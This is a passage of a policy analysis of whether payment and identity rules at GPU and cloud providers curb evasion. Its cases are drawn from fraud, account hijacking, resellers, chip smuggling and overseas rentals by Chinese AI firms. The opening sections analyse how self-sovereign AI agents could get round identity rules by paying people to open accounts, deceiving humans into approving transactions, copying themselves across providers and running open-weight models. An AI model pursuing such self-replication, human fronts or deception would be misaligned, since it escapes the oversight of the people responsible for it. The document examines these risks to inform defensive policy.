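| ACP | A limited payment token | The card issuer, if the token draws on an ordinary card |

Other services have their own reasons to ask whom an agent works for. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking agents that can already pay in cryptocurrency. Singla's *Agent Identity Protocol*, a draft that internet standards bodies haven't adopted, proposes a credential linking an agent to the named human who authorized it. A GPU provider could ask for such a credential along with a stablecoin payment, and the customer could keep their own wallet.

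### Whether an identity rule would stop them

If every compute provider had to match each payment to an identified account holder, an agent with its own wallet could no longer open an account alone. If a person opened one for it, the agent would again have a human sponsor, as at level 1, whom an investigator could question. A company whose own agents start servers all day would be little affected, because it would verify its identity once and let them work under its account.

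Marino and Juels suggest a different check, in which stablecoin companies and similar platforms ask for evidence of human approval when a transaction looks unusual. This could catch an agent that misuses a verified account, but it would interrupt honest users more often. Marino and Juels also warn that an agent might deceive a person into approving.

An agent's most practical way around an identity rule is to have a human open the account. Qu and colleagues expect that many early agents will share a wallet with their developer or send the developer part of their profits. That would give the developer a reason to open accounts for them, but investigators could also trace the shared money to the developer. An agent without a willing developer might pay a stranger instead, which would add to its costs. At least one online service already lets agents hire people for physical tasks.

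Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents less common, but argue that they can't prevent them entirely. An agent can spread across several providers and countries, and a developer who releases one as an experiment or out of malice may not care about the law. This is a good objection to any claim that a payment rule would make such agents impossible.

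Qu and colleagues' condition for copying shows why making agents less common still matters. In the earlier example, a copy that survived 30 days and started another every 20 left 1.5 successors on average. If having to find a person to act as a front doubled the time between copies to 40 days, it would leave 0.75, and the line would die out. A developer could still launch another, and a single agent could do serious harm before providers found it. Qu and colleagues compare such agents to early malware, which was rare at first but had lasting effects.

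A rule limited to GPU rental would also miss many agents. An agent's own program can run on a cheap server without a GPU and query a model hosted by an AI company. To cover such agents, the rule would have to apply to ordinary servers and to companies that sell access to models, including those that take cryptocurrency. Even without such a rule, these companies can close the account of an agent they find misbehaving. Allen and colleagues similarly argue that although a wallet lets an agent make payments automatically, whoever administers its servers can still switch them off.

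An agent can avoid depending on an AI company by running a model whose weights are public. A large one may need eight H100s, which rent for about $22 an hour, or $16,000 a month. The agent would have to rent them from a provider that the rule covers. A smaller model can run on one gaming card in somebody's home, but it would probably be worse at earning money.

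## Which kinds of evasion payment controls catch

Human evaders already rent computers in other people's names, without giving a name, or through a real company while hiding who is behind it. An AI agent that hired a person to open its account would be using the first method. A payment control can block a rental, raise its cost or leave evidence for an investigator, but it does nothing against several kinds of evasion.

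### Anonymous small renters

Hackers were renting servers anonymously long before GPUs became a concern. In July 2018, US prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party and the Clinton campaign. According to the indictment, the officers laundered more than $95,000 and paid for servers and web addresses mostly in bitcoin, which let them avoid banks. At today's price of $2.74 an hour, that money would rent about four H100s for a year.

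A provider that refused payments from unidentified wallets would have turned the officers away. An intelligence service can get a false identity, so the refusal would mainly have delayed them. An amateur has fewer options. When the attack-for-hire site vDOS lost access to PayPal, about three-fifths of its PayPal business disappeared instead of moving to bitcoin. Someone who wants a GPU for an evening's scam might give up just as easily, unless a less careful provider is easy to find.

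The bitcoin payments also left useful evidence. The same pool of coins paid for the server behind a website of stolen emails and for a privacy service the hackers used while running a fake online persona. This connected two parts of the operation, although the payments alone didn't identify the officers. A GPU provider that stored the wallet address with each payment, as the 2021 executive order on cloud customers envisaged, would keep this kind of evidence without refusing any customers.

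### Stolen cards and free trials

Many people who abuse cloud services never intend to pay. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a South African group it calls Automated Libra. The group created more than 130,000 accounts on platforms such as GitHub and Heroku, mined cryptocurrency on those platforms' computers, and left without paying. Unit 42 concluded from the unpaid balances that the group had used stolen or fake cards.

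Each account took little. TechCabal's *How a South African hacker group stole millions in resources* (2023) reports that one of the largest unpaid balances the researchers found was $190, though they suspected that other accounts owed much more. TechCabal assumed an average of $100, or $13 million across 130,000 accounts. That average is a guess, and accounts that used only a free allowance would have owed nothing.

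Refusing anonymous prepaid cards would hardly have hindered this group, because a free trial may need no payment and a stolen credit card has a named holder. Asking for a working card before any trial would have made new accounts harder to open, since each would need a card that no other account had used. If the issuer also asked the cardholder to confirm, a thief with only the card number would usually fail. These checks also lose providers some honest sign-ups, which GPU companies seem willing to accept for their better chips. Akash, for example, asks trial users for a payment method before renting them anything above an older gaming card.

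A stolen identity can be worth far more than a stolen card number. In 2019 US prosecutors charged a Singaporean, Ho Jun Jia, with opening cloud accounts using the name and credit card of a prominent California game developer. He allegedly ran up more than $5 million in unpaid bills mining cryptocurrency, and was briefly one of Amazon's largest cloud customers by data usage. The developer's staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud.

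Those accounts would have met a rule that the payer must match the account holder, because the developer was named as both. A passport check or a confirmation sent to the developer's phone might have stopped the fraud on the first day.

Charles Parks, of Nebraska, obtained $3.5 million of computing from two cloud companies in 2021 without using another person's name. He registered accounts through his own companies, including one called MultiMillionaire LLC, and according to prosecutors, he persuaded the cloud companies to raise his limits and let him pay later. He mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency and didn't pay the bills. Knowing who he was would not have prevented the loss, although it did make him easier to prosecute, and he later pleaded guilty.

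Payment in advance would have limited these losses. Customers who use cryptocurrency or prepaid cards generally pay that way already, so an anonymous customer with $500 of credit is a smaller commercial risk to the provider than a named company with a monthly invoice.

### One customer behind many accounts

AI companies have the same trouble with access to their models, and Anthropic has described how it connected the accounts involved. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It says they used Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

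Payment details helped expose one of these campaigns. Accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent matching requests at coordinated times. But DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, with over 150,000 exchanges, or about 1 percent of the total. Anthropic mentions no payment link for the other two. It traced Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges by matching request metadata with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax's 13 million, it relied on similar metadata and confirmed the timing against the company's published product plans.

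Payment links may find more than 1 percent of such abuse. Anthropic may have had payment evidence that it chose not to publish, since evaders adapt once they know what gave them away. Anthropic could also examine the requests. A GPU provider normally can't see what its customers are running, so a card shared by two accounts would be relatively more useful to it.

Closing accounts one at a time achieved little, because a new account replaced each banned one. Requiring a separate identified payer for every account would make replacements expensive. If a borrowed identity cost $50, a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $1 million to set up, and replacing each banned account would cost another $50. A large AI developer could afford that, but it would have a harder time finding 20,000 people willing to lend their names.

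Payment controls don't affect accounts funded by free credit, which GPU companies give to students and start-ups. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most commonly exploited its routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for those routes.

### Hijacked cloud accounts

A thief who takes over a real customer's account doesn't have to pass any payment check. The account already has a verified owner and a working card, and the owner gets the bill. Google's security staff examined 50 recently compromised machines on its cloud in 2021 and found that intruders had used 86 percent of them to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had seen organizations incur more than $300,000 in computing charges from such attacks.

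When an intruder uses a customer's account, the payment record shows only a large bill, possibly weeks later. A spending cap works much better. At Runpod's limit of $80 an hour for a new account, an intruder would need 156 days of continuous use to run up $300,000. Prepaid credit limits the loss further, because the intruder can spend only what the customer has loaded, unless the account reloads automatically from a saved card.

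Identity rules might make account hijacking more attractive, because a criminal who can't pay anonymously has more reason to use a stolen login. The victim's verified name then appears on every record, so an investigator who trusted those records would question the wrong person first. Any estimate of how many criminals would switch is a guess, but a payment rule has no obvious way to discourage the use of stolen logins, since it doesn't depend on any payment company's cooperation.

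### Resellers

A reseller buys computing under its own name and sells it to customers the original provider never meets. Anthropic reported that one proxy service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the AI developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. The brokers who found Nvidia chips for Chinese engineers in 2024, some of whom paid in cryptocurrency, were also middlemen of this kind.

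Even if investigators know only the reseller's name, they can question the company, and a court may be able to order it to hand over its customer list. But a reseller that accepts stablecoins from anyone may have no useful list. To address this, the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to require foreign resellers of American cloud services to run their own identity programs. A payment rule would also need to cover these resellers, or anonymous customers would rent from them instead.

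Chips also pass through middlemen. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A company with an American address and bank account would pass almost any payment check, whoever owned it.

### Shell companies with genuine bank accounts

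Prosecutions for chip smuggling are the best-documented cases of buyers who hid behind a company. These buyers purchased and shipped chips rather than renting them, but they also had to pay a supplier without revealing the real customer. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that eleven people were charged in four cases between November 2025 and October 2026. In each case, a front company bought the hardware legally from American suppliers, and the paperwork named a buyer that never took delivery.

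One front was a Tampa company called Janford Realtor. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that the defendants received more than $3.8 million by wire from China and that their first two shipments contained about 400 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. In a larger case, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global received more than $50 million in wires that originated in China, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hao Global bought thousands of Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo, and The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

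A ban on cryptocurrency and prepaid cards would not have stopped those wires. Hao Global would also have passed a name check, because it was a real company that could pay from an account in its own name. The transfers from China went to Hao Global, so its bank could see them but Lenovo ordinarily couldn't. A GPU provider would be in the same position and would have to ask where a customer's money came from, so Egan and Heim's warning sign about unclear funding is more useful here than any rule about payment methods.

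The wires gave prosecutors strong evidence, but prosecutors used it after chips had left the country. Hsu's scheme began in October 2024 and lasted eight months, and the Justice Department announced the case in December 2025. In its latest, larger case, the department announced the arrest of the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). Delay matters at least as much for rented chips, because a large training run may take only a few months, and the customer can copy the resulting model file abroad.

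An investigator can trace a shell company to a person more quickly if the company's bank has asked who is behind it. Since 2018, US banks have had to ask most business customers to name anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company and one person who controls it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal to revise these requirements, including how often banks must collect the information. The Trump administration has also eliminated most of the separate reporting of company owners to the government (Sanneh, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, 2026), so the bank's file may be the main record of who owns an American shell company. If banks ask less often, an identity-linked payment will more often lead to an out-of-date name.

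### Contracts with overseas data centers

Chinese AI companies have obtained the largest known quantities of rented chips by signing contracts with data centers outside China. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access in Jakarta to 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* traces the hardware from Nvidia to Aivres, a Californian server maker, and then to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which paid about $100 million. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

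ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned a much larger deployment in Malaysia with a local company, Aolani Cloud. Newswav's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* describes a plan for roughly 36,000 chips at a cost that could exceed $2.5 billion, though Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report. Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million of hardware, so this one customer would have expanded its hardware about 25-fold. An exporter could hardly have missed an increase that large, even without payment data. But TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* explains that the export rules of the time limited where the chips could go, not necessarily who could use them.

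The most contested case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company spun off from a Chinese gaming business. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of its founding in 2023, and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Thairath Online, drawing on customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia, reports that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, and that its clients included the Chinese company Alibaba. Renting chips outside China to a Chinese company was permitted at the time.

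In 2024 the American government began investigating who owned Megaspeed and whether the company had smuggled chips into China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In June 2025 Nvidia, its supplier, put the company on its own no-sell list, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department added it to the trade blacklist, as Revell reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). A data center unit of the investment firm Bain Capital also removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. A rule against anonymous payment would have added nothing, because Megaspeed could be identified without bank records.

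In July 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training its models on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around export controls. The Commerce Department then began mapping how Chinese companies rent chips abroad, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. In *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August article on Wallstreetcn, the magazine *Caijing* explained that remote rental in Southeast Asia did not by itself break American rules. A company broke them if it was on a US blacklist and rented without permission, or if it used a foreign shell company and false documents to deceive a provider about who controlled it.

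The November 2026 rule moved that line by setting a licensing threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. Even if INF Tech's 2,300 chips were no faster than H100s, they would total about three times that threshold. Morrison Foerster writes that the Commerce Department's assertions in the rule about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were lawful are contestable. The view of the lawyers who called INF Tech's deal legal may therefore be disputed.

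A compute provider that signs a contract with ByteDance already knows its customer, so it learns nothing new from an identity-linked payment. Payment records would help mainly if the contract named someone else.

| Kind of evasion | Refusing prepaid cards and wallets with no known holder | Requiring the payer to match an identified account holder | Comparing payment details across accounts | What would do more |
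|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous small renter | Blocks it at providers that comply | Blocks it, unless somebody lends a name | Leaves evidence | The same rule at every provider |
| Stolen card | No effect | Raises the cost | Leaves evidence | Confirmation by the cardholder |
| Free-trial abuse | No effect | Raises the cost, if trials require a card | Leaves evidence, if trials require a card | Smaller trials |
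| One customer, many accounts | Raises the cost | Raises the cost | Leaves evidence | Comparing logins and network traffic |
| Hijacked account | No effect | No effect | No effect | Spending caps |
| Reseller | No effect | Leaves evidence about the reseller only | Little effect | Identity duties for resellers |
| Shell company with a bank account | No effect | Leaves evidence | Leaves evidence, if several companies share an account | Checks on owners and funding |
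| Overseas contract in the customer's own name | No effect | No effect | No effect | Export licensing |

### Where the computing power is

Counting the cases would be misleading because they differ so much in size, so the number of chips is a better comparison. The sums of money in the smaller cases can be converted into chips at today's rental price of about $24,000 a year per H100.

| Case | Scale | Whose name the provider had |
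|---|---|---|
| Russian hackers' servers, by 2018 | $95,000, or 4 H100s for a year | False names or none |
| Hijacked accounts, Microsoft's figure | $300,000, or 12 H100s for a year | The victim's |
| Charles Parks, 2021 | $3.5 million, or 146 H100s for a year | His own companies' |
| Ho Jun Jia, charged in 2019 | $5 million, or 208 H100s for a year | A game developer's |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | INF Tech's |
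| ByteDance in Malaysia, as planned | About 36,000 Blackwell chips | ByteDance's |
| Megaspeed's imports | About 136,000 Nvidia chips | Alibaba's, among others |

The conversion is rough because the frauds took place when chips were slower and cloud prices were different, and nobody has shown that all of Megaspeed's customers were Chinese. But the gap is too wide for these problems to close. The amounts in the four smaller cases would together rent about 370 H100s for a year, while INF Tech alone had six times as many chips of a faster type.

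A rule against anonymous payment would have directly affected only the Russian hackers. The two frauds involved named accounts, and the big renters were companies that journalists could identify and contact. Journalists reported little about how the big renters paid. Even if one had paid in stablecoins, the data center would still have known who the customer was, because it had built or bought the capacity for that customer. The payments on record in the smuggling cases were bank wires.

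### What investigators are likely to miss

This comparison includes only discovered cases, and anonymous renters are harder to discover. Reporters found Megaspeed's chips in customs data, and they can look up companies in public registers. Prosecutors build cases from shipping papers and bank records. It is easier to find a company through these sources than a person with only a cryptocurrency wallet and an email address, which may partly explain why most known evaders used banks.

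Anonymous rental on the scale of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would be hard to overlook in the financial accounts of the companies selling it. If each anonymous renter held one account at Runpod's starting limit of $80 an hour and used all of it around the clock, matching Megaspeed would take about 4,700 accounts. Together they would spend roughly $3.3 billion a year, about two-thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue.

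However, about 80 accounts renting up to the limit would be enough to match INF Tech's 2,300 chips. If investigators had a 1 percent chance of finding each account, they would have a 45 percent chance of finding none. Anonymous payment could therefore hide the use of a few thousand chips without any case becoming public. Whether it does is unknown, and the shortage of known cases is poor evidence either way.

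A few thousand chips rented through 80 supposedly separate customers would be less useful than INF Tech's, because they would be scattered. Training a large model on them would create constant traffic between those customers, which a provider would notice. The chips would suit work that divides into independent pieces, such as running a finished model for a scam or breaking passwords, but a single account is often enough for that.

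A leading model is also hard to keep secret. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, its performance drew American attention to the source of the company's chips without anyone studying its payments. A developer that wants customers has to show them the model, so the bias toward discovered cases is probably mild for leading models. It could be severe for military projects that nobody announces and for small crimes whose victims never learn that a GPU was involved.

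Providers could measure small-scale evasion better than investigators can. A company that accepts unidentified payments could pick 1,000 of those accounts at random, ask each for identification, and count how many belonged to barred customers or criminals. If it found three, the true share would probably lie between 0.06 and 0.9 percent. Some honest customers and most of the guilty ones would refuse to identify themselves, so the provider would have to report refusals separately. Even so, a random sample would be more informative than a collection of court cases.

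The pattern may also change, because the big renters described here mostly had no reason to hide. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent chips in Malaysia or Indonesia under its own name. Several tried to secure more capacity that month, before Washington could tighten the rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Companies that can no longer rent openly will have a motive to hide. Anyone who needs thousands of linked chips is more likely to use a shell company than an anonymous wallet, since no provider reserves a whole building for an anonymous customer.
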